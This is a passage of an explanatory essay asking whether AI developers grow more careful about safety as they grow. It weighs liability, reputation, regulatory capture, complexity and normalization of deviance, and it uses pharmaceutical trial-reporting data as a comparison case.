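# Do AI developers become more careful about safety as they grow?

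## What the question means and how to measure it

An AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. OpenAI and Anthropic are independent companies, while Google DeepMind is part of a larger one. Some developers have grown within a few years from small research groups into businesses with thousands of staff and a vast number of users. Their products can do ordinary harm, such as giving dangerous medical advice, and many researchers fear that far more capable models could cause a catastrophe. AI law is still new, so much depends on how careful developers choose to be.

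People disagree about how growth affects a developer's care about safety. Optimists claim that a developer becomes safer as it gains money, staff, users and public attention, because it can afford more safety work and has more to lose. Others argue that growth mostly brings political influence, which helps the firm shape the rules it must follow, and complexity, which makes its own habits harder to change.

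### Shah's argument and its rival

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave a version of the optimistic view in an interview with the research group AI Impacts, *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). He argued that AI will improve gradually, so systems will fail in small ways before they fail in fatal ones, and researchers will notice the small failures and fix the cause instead of patching the symptom. He also argued that the institutions building AI will take care for their own sake, since they would not survive the end of humanity either. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, Shah said a state gains something from being able to destroy the other side. He estimated a very roughly 90% chance that AI would not wipe out humanity by working against it, even without extra work by people who specialise in preventing that. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, summarised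 his case as resting mostly on gradual progress and researchers' habit of correcting mistakes, with institutions' self-interest as a supporting point.

Shah's argument is narrower than the optimistic claim because it concerns only extinction. A developer would not share in the harm to a defrauded customer in the same way. The argument also applies to developers of any size, since extinction would kill a start-up's founders as well as a large company's directors. To conclude that developers become more careful as they grow, one has to add a premise, perhaps that larger developers build the most capable models and so meet the danger first, with more people to deal with it. That may well be true, but it needs separate evidence.

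The interviewers asked Shah whether competition would push developers to carry on despite safety failures. He thought this "somewhat untrue". In a more recent model from the University of Chicago, however, a high degree of competition can make the race between firms riskier even though they know that unsafe AI might end in catastrophe, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work). Shah doubted this. He expected capabilities to keep improving on all sides, with no moment at which anybody could say they had won. The disagreement is therefore more about how much developers think first place is worth than about whether they fear disaster.

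Robert Wiblin interviewed Shah, by then head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, on December 4, 2025, for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Shah still thought a catastrophe of this kind unlikely, but now because he had seen no convincing argument that it was the default outcome, and because he expected many of the problems to show up early enough for researchers to work on them. The point about shared disaster did not come up. He was less positive about companies than in 2019. He said they do care, but a model such as Google's Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that improves safety can interfere with several others in ways nobody foresaw. He said a company can therefore manage only a few safety improvements at a time, and outsiders do better to treat it as "apathetic" than as an adversary. He wanted outside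 auditors to look at what companies do.

The 2019 argument was about motive, but in 2025 Shah took the motive for granted and talked about capacity. Growth could increase or reduce that capacity, because a bigger developer has more engineers to make a change and probably more products for the change to break. Shah did not say which effect is larger. In 2019 he had said that case studies of how people dealt with earlier technologies could change his mind about how AI researchers handle problems, so the history of other industries is a fair test of his view.

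The rival claim, from the economics of regulation, is usually called regulatory capture, which means that a regulator or rule comes to serve the firms it governs at the public's expense. A few firms with a great deal at stake in a rule have more reason to work on it than millions of consumers with little at stake each. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), following the economist George Stigler, treats capture as predictable even without corruption, since expertise and a revolving door between regulator and industry are enough to produce it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the technology companies calling for regulation often play a decisive part in writing it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) adds that heavy compliance costs protect large AI developers because nobody else can pay them.

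Both claims can be true of the same company. A developer could test its models more thoroughly every year while lobbying against a law that would require it to. The claims conflict only if the developer is careful mainly because a regulator requires it, since its influence over the regulator then weakens its reason to be careful.

### Size, growth and visibility

Size is a firm's scale at one moment, measured by its staff, revenue, assets or users. Growth is how fast that scale changes. Visibility is how closely the public, the press, the courts and regulators watch the firm. The three tend to rise together, so it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of another.

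Two developers of the same size can have grown at very different rates. Suppose both have 4,000 employees, but a year ago one had 3,800 and the other had 1,000. At the second, at least three in four employees arrived within the year, and few of them know why the company adopted its safety procedures. Visibility doesn't always match size or growth rate. A developer with 200 staff can release a model that gets wide press coverage, while a very large firm can train models for internal use that hardly anyone outside has heard of. If attention makes firms careful, the small, famous developer should behave better than the large, obscure one, but if money makes them careful, the large one should behave better.

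When a developer is part of a larger firm, anyone measuring its size has to decide whether to count the parent's resources. The parent's cash matters when a court awards damages. The number of people who test a model before release depends on the developer itself and on how much the parent lets it spend.

### Four measures of safety

"Safer" can refer to what a firm promises (commitment), what it spends (effort), what it does (practice) or what harm results (outcome). A firm can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on another, and much of the disagreement about AI developers comes from people using different measures.

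Safety effort can rise by one measure and fall by another. If a developer grows from 200 to 2,000 employees and its safety staff grows from 20 to 60, the safety team has tripled, but its share of the company has fallen from 10% to 3%. Someone who thinks safety research is a fixed set of problems will care about the size of the team, while someone who thinks every new product needs checking will care about its share.

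An example Shah gave to Wiblin shows how a developer's promises can differ from its practice. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy was a safety framework, meaning a published policy that ties dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards, and it freely used the language of commitment. Later versions softened the wording, and the third, which came out after the interview, mostly dropped the term. Google's first framework never used the word "commit", and critics called it weak. Shah nonetheless found Google's words easier to trust, because the company promises only what it expects to do. He works for Google, which may bias his comparison, but his reasoning still holds, since a developer can keep all its promises by promising little and may later revise more ambitious ones.

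Some evidence suggests that this split follows size. *Organizing Corporate Social Responsibility in Small and Large Firms* (Baumann-Pauly, Wickert and colleagues, 2013) compared five Swiss multinationals (ABB, Credit Suisse, Nestlé, Novartis and UBS) with seven small and medium-sized Swiss textile firms. The researchers held 29 interviews between 2007 and 2010, checked the answers against company documents and outside sources, and graded each firm on a five-step scale from denying responsibility to leading others. The multinationals had strong public commitments and well-developed reporting, but all except Novartis had barely begun to build those commitments into training, incentives and complaints procedures. Most of the small firms reached the top two steps for internal practice but published little. A manager at one of them said that a report would be expensive and change nothing. The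 researchers attribute the difference to cost. A report takes a small share of a multinational's budget, but changing what tens of thousands of employees do every day is expensive. A firm of 25 people can change its daily practices cheaply, but a report is expensive relative to its budget. A later theoretical paper, *Walking and Talking Corporate Social Responsibility* (Wickert, Scherer and Spence, 2016), named the two patterns the "large firm implementation gap" and the "small firm communication gap".

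Twelve firms are too few to settle much, and the way the researchers chose them partly determined the answer. They chose the multinationals because these had signed the UN Global Compact, a voluntary code, at its launch in 2000, so these firms had already made strong commitments. They looked for small firms likely to offer rich material on putting responsibility into practice. The small firms also came from a different industry, and social responsibility is broader than safety. The study does show that a gap between promise and practice exists and that an outsider who reads only reports will miss it.

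People care most about outcomes, which can be measured for ordinary harms by counting them, but this doesn't work for catastrophes. Suppose developers have operated for a combined ten company-years without a disaster. If the annual chance of one were 26% per company, ten clean years would still happen about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). By the usual statistical standard, the clean record does not rule out any annual risk below about a quarter. Anyone worried about rare disasters therefore has to judge developers mostly by their practices, and hope that those practices reduce the risk.

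Compliance means doing what a law or a signed commitment requires. It may or may not reduce harm, since a developer can file every document on time and still hurt as many people as before.

### Three comparisons, and the word "predictably"

Researchers can compare large firms with small ones today, follow one firm as it grows, or follow the whole industry over the years. These are different questions, and an answer to one is weak evidence about the others.

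Comparing large and small firms today is the easiest method, but its results are also the easiest to misread because the two groups differ in age, product and country as well as size. If large developers publish more safety tests, growth may have led them to do so, or they may have done so since they were small.

Following a single firm over time removes that problem, since the firm is compared with itself. But a developer that doubled in size between 2023 and 2025 also faced new laws, better testing tools and fiercer competition, so it needs to be compared with developers that did not grow over those years.

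An industry may become safer because regulators learn, customers get choosier, or the worst firms close, even if growth makes no individual firm more careful. An industry's record is therefore useful for a forecast about the AI industry as a whole, but a poor guide to whether a particular company will improve.

The claim that AI developers predictably become more careful as they grow requires more than improvement on average. If 55 of 100 growing developers improve their safety practices and 45 get worse, the average may rise, but a prediction that any one of them will improve will be wrong nearly half the time. Even if 80 of 100 improve, that isn't evidence that growth matters if 80 of 100 developers that stayed the same size improved too. Growth predicts improvement if someone who knows that a developer is growing, and who says in advance which measure will improve and by when, is right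 clearly more often than someone who ignores growth. The pattern should also hold in bad years, such as when a competitor pulls ahead, because care is hardest to maintain then.

### How the records mislead

The simplest mistake is to count incidents without adjusting for the amount of activity. Say a developer has 10 million users and 100 harmful incidents in one year, and 100 million users and 500 incidents in a later year. The count has risen fivefold, but the rate has halved from 10 per million users to 5. The rate is better evidence of the developer's care, but the public still suffers five times the harm, so a regulator may reasonably look at the count first.

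Detection is harder to correct for. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires makers of automated driving systems to report certain crashes. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains why the totals should not be used to rank companies. Companies do not have to say how many vehicles they run or how far these drive, and a manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes than a rival because it hears about more of them. When NHTSA first released the figures, it warned that they "cannot be used to compare the safety of manufacturers against one another".

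Whether a company detects an incident also depends partly on its own choices. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes that involved Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when federal investigators contacted it after a month. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that programme to transmit crash data. AI developers that monitor their models closely will likewise find misbehaviour that other developers miss and so never have to report.

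Suppose inspectors visit 100 plants owned by large firms and 100 owned by small ones.

| | Large firms | Small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 100 | 100 |
| Violations that occurred | 10 | 20 |
| Share that inspectors detected | 90% | 30% |
| Violations on record | 9 | 6 |

Suppose large firms commit 10 violations and small firms commit 20, but inspectors detect 90% of the large firms' violations and only 30% of the small firms'. The records then show 9 violations for large firms and 6 for small ones, so the large firms look 50% worse even though they committed half as many. With these true counts, the order reverses whenever inspectors are more than twice as likely to catch a large firm's violation. Dividing each recorded count by its detection rate gives the true count, but in practice hardly anyone knows the detection rate. The best remedy is to inspect a random sample of both groups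 with equal effort.

The same arithmetic applies to one firm over time. Suppose a developer has 20 violations, of which outsiders detect 30%. After it grows into a famous company, it has 10 violations, of which they detect 90%. Its detected violations rise from 6 to 9 even though its actual violations have halved. Companies can abuse this argument by attributing every rise in reported incidents to better reporting. That explanation is credible only if the company can show what changed in its monitoring.

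Lenient enforcement has the opposite effect. Suppose the regulator quietly settles five of the large firms' nine recorded violations and penalises the other four, but penalises all six of the small firms' violations. The large firms then have four penalties and the small firms have six. This correctly suggests that the large firms are more careful, but only because one distortion has offset another. If the two groups had been equally careless, the same leniency would have made the large firms look better than they were.

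Survivorship distorts comparisons even when inspectors make no errors. Suppose there are 100 small firms, 50 careful ones with one violation a year each and 50 careless ones with three. The average is two. If 40 of the careless firms go bankrupt and the rest grow, the 60 large firms that remain average 1.33. Violations per firm have fallen by a third, although no firm has changed its behaviour. Selection could have the opposite effect in AI if the market rewards whoever releases first, because the cautious developers may then be the ones that disappear.

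The last mistake is to treat disclosure as a measure of safety. In 2008 the UN Global Compact began to expel members that failed to file a progress report. Baumann-Pauly and colleagues note that by July 2012 it had expelled more than 3,670 firms, nearly 70% of them small or medium-sized. This doesn't show that small firms behave worse, because the firms were expelled for missing paperwork, and the 70% means little unless we know what share of all members were small or medium-sized. Published safety frameworks and test reports for AI models can be misread in the same way, as can the scores that outsiders compute from them. Disclosure is valuable because outsiders can check very little without it, but a long report isn't evidence that a developer is careful until somebody has compared it with what the developer does.

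## Why growth could make a firm more or less careful

Economists and sociologists have described many ways growth could change how careful a firm is, and few depend on size alone. One depends on how a firm's assets compare with the harm it can do, another on its profit margin, and another on how many parts of its operation can affect each other. Two developers that grow at the same pace can therefore end up with different reasons to be careful.

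### What a firm can lose in court

A court can't collect more than a firm owns. A firm is judgment-proof if it could not pay for the harm it might cause, and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects its behaviour. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the yearly chance of an accident at that level of care, and H the harm that an accident would do. Each extra dollar of care lowers the chance of an accident, but by less than the dollar before. Society does best by minimising the cost of care plus the expected harm:

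x + p(x)H

Under strict liability, a firm must pay for any accident it causes, however careful it was. But a firm with assets A cannot lose more than A, so it minimises

x + p(x)min(H, A)

The socially best level of spending on care is the point where one more dollar prevents only one dollar of expected harm. A firm whose assets are smaller than the harm stops earlier, because it counts only the harm it would pay for. In Shavell's model, a firm with very few assets takes no care. Care then rises with assets, and a firm that is indifferent to risk reaches the socially best level once its assets equal the harm.

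A precaution that costs $50m a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10bn harm from 2% to 1% is worth buying, because it saves $100m a year in expectation. A firm with $1bn in assets would lose only $1bn in the accident, so it values the precaution at $10m and declines. A firm with $20bn would bear the whole loss, so it values the precaution at $100m and buys it. The decision changes at $5bn, where 1% of the firm's assets equals the cost of the precaution.

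If the harm is $10 trillion instead, the same cut in risk is worth $100bn a year to society. A firm with $1 trillion counts only $10bn of that, or a tenth.

| Firm's assets | Value to the firm if the harm is $10bn | Value to the firm if the harm is $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $10m | $10m |
| $5bn | $50m | $50m |
| $20bn | $100m | $200m |
| $1 trillion | $100m | $10bn |
| Value to society | $100m | $100bn |

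The $1 trillion firm would still buy the $50m precaution, but it would refuse one that cost $15bn, even if that saved the public $100bn. Growth gives a firm reason to buy more precautions, but it still leaves too little incentive to prevent the largest catastrophes, because no firm owns enough to pay for them. The harm a developer can do may also grow. If its assets rise tenfold while the worst harm its models could do rises a hundredfold, it can pay for a smaller share of that harm than before.

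A negligence rule can lead a firm to take care at a smaller size, because a firm that takes the care the law requires owes nothing even if an accident happens. If the law requires the $50m precaution, the firm compares $50m with the 2% chance of losing everything it has, and it complies once its assets reach $2.5bn instead of $5bn. This only works if courts can judge what counts as adequate care, which is hard in a field as new as AI.

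Compulsory insurance could make a small firm take into account all the harm it might cause, because its premium would reflect that harm. Shavell found that such insurance makes firms more careful if insurers can observe their precautions and set premiums accordingly. If insurers can't, an insured firm has less reason to be careful than when its own assets were at risk. Shavell later added, in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), that such requirements can keep out firms with few assets even when their activity would have been worthwhile.

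In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes punitive damages for near misses, which are smaller accidents arising from the same risk. Suppose a developer creates a one in 10,000 chance each year of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $1bn a year. If near misses happen in one year out of 100, a court would have to award $100bn for each to make the developer bear the full expected harm. A $1 trillion firm could pay that but a $20bn firm could not, so under Weil's rule growth would strengthen a firm's incentive to prevent even catastrophes. A post by the Institute for Law & AI concedes that liability has trouble with such risks if they are unlikely to cause smaller accidents first.

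This assumes that victims can trace the harm to the firm, that the court can reach the firm's own assets, not just those of a thinly funded subsidiary, and that managers mind losing them. If the model is right, care should rise with assets up to the size of the likely harm and then level off. A stricter liability law should also change rich firms' behaviour more than poor ones'. Researchers have tested this second prediction in oil and chemicals. If firms with far more money than they could ever owe still become more careful as they grow, the cause must be something else.

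### Reputation and scrutiny

A firm that cheats on quality can also lose its customers. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when that threat is enough to keep a firm honest if no court enforces its promises. They assumed that every buyer hears at once when a firm cheats and never buys from it on trust again. Even then, a firm will cheat if its price only just covers its costs, because it loses no profit when customers leave. It stays honest only if it earns a steady profit above the costs it could recover by leaving the business, and if that profit is worth more over time than the one-off gain from cheating.

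At an interest rate r, a yearly profit of π from honest trading is worth π/r today, and a single year's profit of g from cheating is worth g/(1+r). The firm stays honest as long as g/π is less than (1+r)/r. At an interest rate of 5%, cheating would have to bring in 21 times a year's honest profit to be worth as much as staying honest. At 30%, which may be more realistic for a start-up that expects a rival to overtake it soon, it would have to bring in about 4.3 times.

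In this account, a firm stays careful to protect the profit it expects from later sales. Growth often increases that profit, but a very large developer in a price war may have less to lose than a small one with loyal customers. Size itself does help in one case, when buyers hear about cheating only from friends and family. Klein and Leffler note that a larger firm then gains less from cheating, because a cheated buyer's friends are more likely to be its customers too.

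But customers can punish only what they notice. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice may cost its developer sales, but customers usually can't notice a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and the victims might never have been customers. Reputational losses, like liability, also can't exceed the firm's whole value. If reputation is what makes developers careful, we should see customers leave after a well-publicised failure, and the developers with the most future profit at stake do the most to prevent another.

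Scrutiny by the press, regulators and researchers makes a firm more likely to pay for the harm it causes. In the liability model, if outsiders trace a harm to the firm with probability d, the firm minimises x + d·p(x)min(H, A). When d is 30%, even the richest firm expects the $50m precaution against a $10bn harm to save it only $30m, so it doesn't take the precaution. When d is 90%, any firm with more than about $5.6bn in assets will take it. Growth in assets alone may therefore not make a firm more careful if it receives little scrutiny.

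The drawback is that scrutiny encourages developers to focus on what outsiders can see. A closely watched developer might improve its published test reports and neglect the security of its internal systems. That pattern would be evidence that scrutiny, not wealth, caused the improvement. Quick improvement at a developer that became famous without growing much would also be evidence of this. Nobody could overlook the largest catastrophes, so scrutiny helps with those mainly by exposing smaller failures beforehand.

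### Costs that stay the same as a firm grows

A fixed compliance cost takes up a smaller share of a large firm's revenue than of a small one's. If testing a model before release costs $10m, that is 10% of revenue for a developer that earns $100m and 0.1% for one that earns $10bn. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Established drug companies can handle the cost of US drug approval far better than small innovators can, and the Dodd-Frank banking rules of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business.

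Much AI safety testing is a fixed cost, because a developer can run the same tests on a model whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. Staff training costs more with every new employee. Baumann-Pauly and colleagues gave the same explanation for why the Swiss multinationals they studied were good at reporting and poor at changing daily practice. If fixed costs explain how AI developers behave, large developers should be well ahead of small ones on tests and documentation, and level or behind on work that has to reach every employee and product.

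A firm that can afford to be careful also needs a reason to be. A large firm's cost advantage may give it a reason to want strict rules, because they hurt its rivals more. In their introduction to the essay collection *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022), Filippo Lancieri and Luigi Zingales mention that Hewlett Packard pushed for stricter environmental controls to raise a competitor's costs.

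### Influence over the rules

George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually obtain regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Because an industry has far more at stake in a regulation than any voter, it will offer a political party votes and money in return for it. Stigler thought most industries would prefer limits on new competitors to a cash subsidy, since a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

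He also tested the idea on American states' truck weight limits in the early 1930s. States set higher limits where farmers had many trucks, roads were good, and railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. His tests on occupational licensing gave weaker results, with more than half of the estimated effects too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

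Stigler's theory is about industries, so it doesn't imply that a single firm's influence grows in proportion to its size. He conjectured that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into a political campaign, which would matter if a few developers came to dominate AI. But he thought that politics gives small firms more weight than the market does. For example, under the US oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%.

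The legal scholar Cary Coglianese wrote in ProMarket that Stigler overclaimed, and Peltzman, Stigler's student, partly agrees. In an essay for the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, Peltzman argues that industries often, perhaps mainly, resist new regulation. They fought the consumer reforms of the Progressive Era and the environmental and workplace safety rules of the 1970s. But once a regulator exists, the industry usually plays a prominent part in what it does. Peltzman's view seems a better guide to AI than Stigler's, because AI safety rules resemble those of the 1970s more than they resemble airline licensing.

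On Peltzman's account, a developer's opposition to a bill is no evidence that it won't later capture the regulator. Who writes the technical standards after the law passes, and who gets exemptions, is better evidence. To show that capture made the developer less careful, one would also have to find that its safety practices got worse when the rules were loosened. If it kept testing as thoroughly as before, its influence may have harmed the public in some other way, perhaps by keeping out competitors.

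### Expected rescue

A firm may grow so important that its owners expect the government to rescue it. In the liability model, let g be the share of the owners' loss that they expect a rescue to cover. They then minimise x + p(x)(1 − g)min(H, A). Without a rescue, the firm with $20bn values the $50m precaution at $100m. If it expects a rescue to cover 60% of the loss, it values the precaution at only $40m and declines it, as it would have when it was small. With these numbers, the firm declines whenever g is above 50%, so even a rather doubtful rescue could cancel the extra care that came with growth.

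The effect of an expected rescue depends on whom the government saves. If it protects the lenders but lets the shareholders lose everything, the shareholders still have a reason to be careful. But the lenders have less reason to ask about risks and may lend on terms that ignore them. An AI developer could come to expect rescue if hospitals, armies or banks relied on its models, or if its debts were large enough to threaten its lenders. A sign of this would be lenders charging the developer less interest than an equally risky firm that nobody would save. Banking offers the best tests because governments have rescued large banks and have also tried to convince them that they won't do so again.

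### Complexity

In the mechanisms so far, a firm chooses how careful to be by comparing costs and benefits. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), argued that in some systems accidents are inevitable even when people try hard to prevent them. These systems are both interactively complex, meaning that separate failures can combine in ways nobody expected, and tightly coupled, meaning that a failure in one part quickly has large effects on others. Their operators may not understand what is going wrong until it is too late.

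A *Book Review* written for a university course retells Perrow's main example, the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant on March 28, 1979. Two cooling pumps stopped, probably because a leak of about a cup of water had caused a false signal. The emergency pumps started, but workers had closed the pumps' valves during maintenance two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the lights that would have shown this. A relief valve then opened as intended but stuck open. The control panel indicated that the valve had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. All four failures happened within thirteen seconds, and the open valve drained a third of the coolant over the next 140 minutes.

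Perrow thought that organisations could not easily manage systems that are tightly coupled and whose parts interact unexpectedly. Unexpected interactions require the people on the spot to use their own judgement, while tight coupling requires central control, because what one operator does changes another's task. Extra safeguards can make matters worse by adding more parts that interact. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system contributed to the meltdown.

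On this view, growth is dangerous if it adds connected parts. Five products that can all affect one another form 10 pairs that might interact badly, while 50 products form 1,225. A developer that connects its model to email, payment systems and other companies' software gains connections much faster than it gains staff. Experience with the smaller system may also be a poor guide to the larger one. At the time of the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry had 500 reactor-years of operation, but fewer than 35 came from reactors as large as the one that failed.

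However, complexity depends more on a firm's technology than on its size. A small company that ran a nuclear plant would face the same problem, and a large company that kept its products separate might avoid it. Perrow's claim is also hard to refute, because he allowed that "normal" accidents could be rare. His critics point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. For AI, incident reports would be the most useful evidence. If a growing share of a developer's failures came from combinations of faults that were harmless on their own, and the failure rate rose despite higher safety spending, Perrow's explanation would fit better than one based on incentives.

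### Gradual acceptance of deviations

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-ring seals in its booster rockets had failed to hold back hot gas. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2016) recounts that the night before the launch, engineers at the rockets' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, advised against launching with the seals below 53°F. NASA managers challenged their analysis, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle took off at 36°F. The official investigation led most people to conclude that managers had broken the rules under pressure to stay on schedule.

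The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose book first came out in 1996, expected to find the same thing. But according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she concluded from the archives that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedure. Hot gas had damaged the seals on earlier flights. Each time, engineers studied the damage and made repairs, and the shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up after a piece of insulating foam hit its wing, and the investigation board, on which Vaughan served, reached conclusions similar to those about Challenger.

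People who accept more risk after each success forget that a few successes are weak evidence of safety. This can happen without growth, but growth can speed it up. A developer that releases a model every month has more occasions to grant an exception than one that releases a model every year. If most of its staff are new, they may mistake the current level of tolerance for the original standard. But larger firms are more likely to have written standards, without which the drift is hard to notice. Vaughan's cases can't show how often drift leads to disaster, because researchers seldom study organisations that tolerated similar faults without having one. Someone with access to a developer's records could list the exceptions it granted over successive releases. Vaughan's account would gain support if the limits loosened after uneventful releases without new evidence that looser limits were safe.

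### New staff, investors and rivals

Some developers begin with founders who worry a great deal about safety. As the company grows, it hires people for other reasons, such as skill in sales or engineering, and sells shares to investors who want a return. If the founders own 60% of the company and their stake shrinks by a fifth in each of four funding rounds, they end up with about 25%. They may keep control through special voting shares, but they still depend on investors for the next round.

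Diluting founders' control makes a firm less careful only if the founders cared more about safety than the people who joined later. Some founders are reckless, and a new finance chief or a cautious pension fund may restrain them. To test the idea, one could compare developers whose founders kept control with those whose founders lost it. If both groups relaxed their safety practices at about the same time, dilution was probably not the cause.

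Competition is a more likely cause in that case, since it affects all developers at once. It raises the private cost of care. Suppose the $50m precaution also delays a release, and the developer loses $80m in profit on sales that go to a rival. The precaution then costs the developer $130m, more than the $100m it is worth even to the $20bn firm. Society loses much less from the delay, because the rival gains most of what the developer loses. Competition can also weaken the incentive in Klein and Leffler's model by reducing the profit that a firm would lose with its reputation.

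Growth can make a developer more or less careful, depending on how close its rivals are. A developer that has pulled far ahead can delay without losing its lead, while one that has just caught up with the leaders is in a closer race, and the value of winning may have risen too. The Institute for Law & AI warns that pressure from a new competitor could make the leading developers move faster and take less care, and that liability could not feasibly make the new competitor pay for the resulting harm. Researchers could measure the effect by comparing how long a developer tests its models when a rival has just released a strong one with how long it tests them when no rival is close. The models would have to be of similar importance, since a minor update needs less testing.

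## Pharmaceuticals: better reporting by large firms, and large penalties

Drug companies range from start-ups with one untested compound to corporations with tens of thousands of staff, and all of them test treatments in clinical trials. If a company publishes the trials that went well and leaves out the rest, doctors will think its drugs work better than they do. Anyone can look up whether and when a trial's results appeared, so researchers can compare thousands of organisations without relying on the organisations' own accounts.

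### Who reports trial results on time

A US law of 2007 requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov. A sponsor is the organisation that starts and controls a trial, such as a company, a university or a government agency. It must post the results within a year of the last patient's final check for the main outcome. The government did not bring in a rule settling which trials the law covers until 2017, and the first results under that rule were due in January 2018.

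*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined all 316,342 trials on the register as of September 16, 2019, and found 4,209 whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 1,722 of these on time (40.9%) and for another 964 late, bringing the total reported to 63.8%. The other 1,523 had no results. The share reported on time had not improved since July 2018.

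The researchers also compared compliance among sponsors, splitting them into four groups by the number of trials each had ever registered. The odds of reporting on time were 11.84 times as high for sponsors with the most trials as for those with the fewest (95% confidence interval 9.36 to 14.99). The odds of reporting at all were 17.11 times as high. Both figures adjust for other differences between the trials, such as the type of sponsor, the phase of testing and the country.

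Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of a group's trials report on time, the odds are 20/80, or 0.25. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. It is easy to misread 11.84 as "nearly twelve times as likely", but what it means for the actual rates depends on where the weaker group starts:

| On-time rate of sponsors with the fewest trials | Their odds | Odds multiplied by 11.84 | Implied rate of sponsors with the most trials |
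|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.32 | 57% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 2.96 | 75% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 11.84 | 92% |

These starting rates are only illustrations. In the middle row, the sponsors with the most trials are 3.7 times as likely to report on time. Their 75% rate would be 70% at the low end of the confidence interval and 79% at the high end, so the gap is large either way.

However, the number of trials a sponsor has registered measures its experience with trials, not its size. A university can have registered thousands of trials, while a rich company that mostly sells old medicines may have registered very few. About half of the trials due to report results had sponsors outside industry. Companies had 3.08 times the odds of reporting on time that universities and other private sponsors had. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with 31.4% reported on time, although the government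 made the law and no drug company has more money or staff.

### A law without fines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the US, can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial with overdue results. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the agency could have collected over $4bn in fines by September 2019. They found no fines and no public record of other enforcement of the 2017 rule. An FDA analyst had told them in 2018 that the agency wanted voluntary compliance.

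Fear of fines is a poor explanation for why large sponsors report better than small ones. At the 2019 rate of $12,103 a day, one overdue trial would cost $4.4m a year. That could ruin a start-up but would barely affect a large corporation, so small companies had at least as much reason to worry. They may have been less able to comply, since the cost of tracking deadlines is a greater burden for a company with two trials than for one with 200.

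People who deal with late sponsors disagree about why they fail to report on time. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accuses companies of suppressing unfavourable results. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, Wicks and Clissold (2026) write that in their experience as lawyers the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible. Sometimes the original sponsor no longer exists. If the lawyers are right, growth should help, because larger companies can afford better administration and are less likely to close, but it may not help much if Makary is right, since a company with a big-selling drug has more to lose from a bad result. DeVito and colleagues found that companies were more likely than other sponsors to report by the deadline, but that once a company's trial was overdue, it was more likely to stay unreported. This is compatible with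 both views, because the unreported trials could include results that companies wanted to hide as well as trials by companies that had closed.

Reporting seems to have improved somewhat since then. An internal analysis published by the FDA (2026) found that 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers have no reported results, compared with 36.2% in the 2019 study. The two analyses used different methods, and the newer one counts late reports as reported, so the share of trials reported on time could still be far below 70%. The FDA also cites newer research on individual sponsors, which found that large companies generally report better than academic medical centres.

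The FDA has become a little more active. On March 30, 2026, it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. It had sent only 232 preliminary warnings since 2013, according to Wicks and Clissold, and eight formal notices since 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page shows that the formal notices went to five companies, a foundation and two doctors, and it lists no fines. None of the five companies is among the industry's largest, but eight cases are too few to show whether large firms comply better or get gentler treatment. The agency refused a petition to impose fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, but agreed to publish its preliminary warnings. In October 2026 it wrote to two more small companies, Duchesnay and Addex, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo,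 2026). The letter to Duchesnay concerns a single trial, of a drug for nausea in pregnant adolescents.

### Large companies against smaller ones

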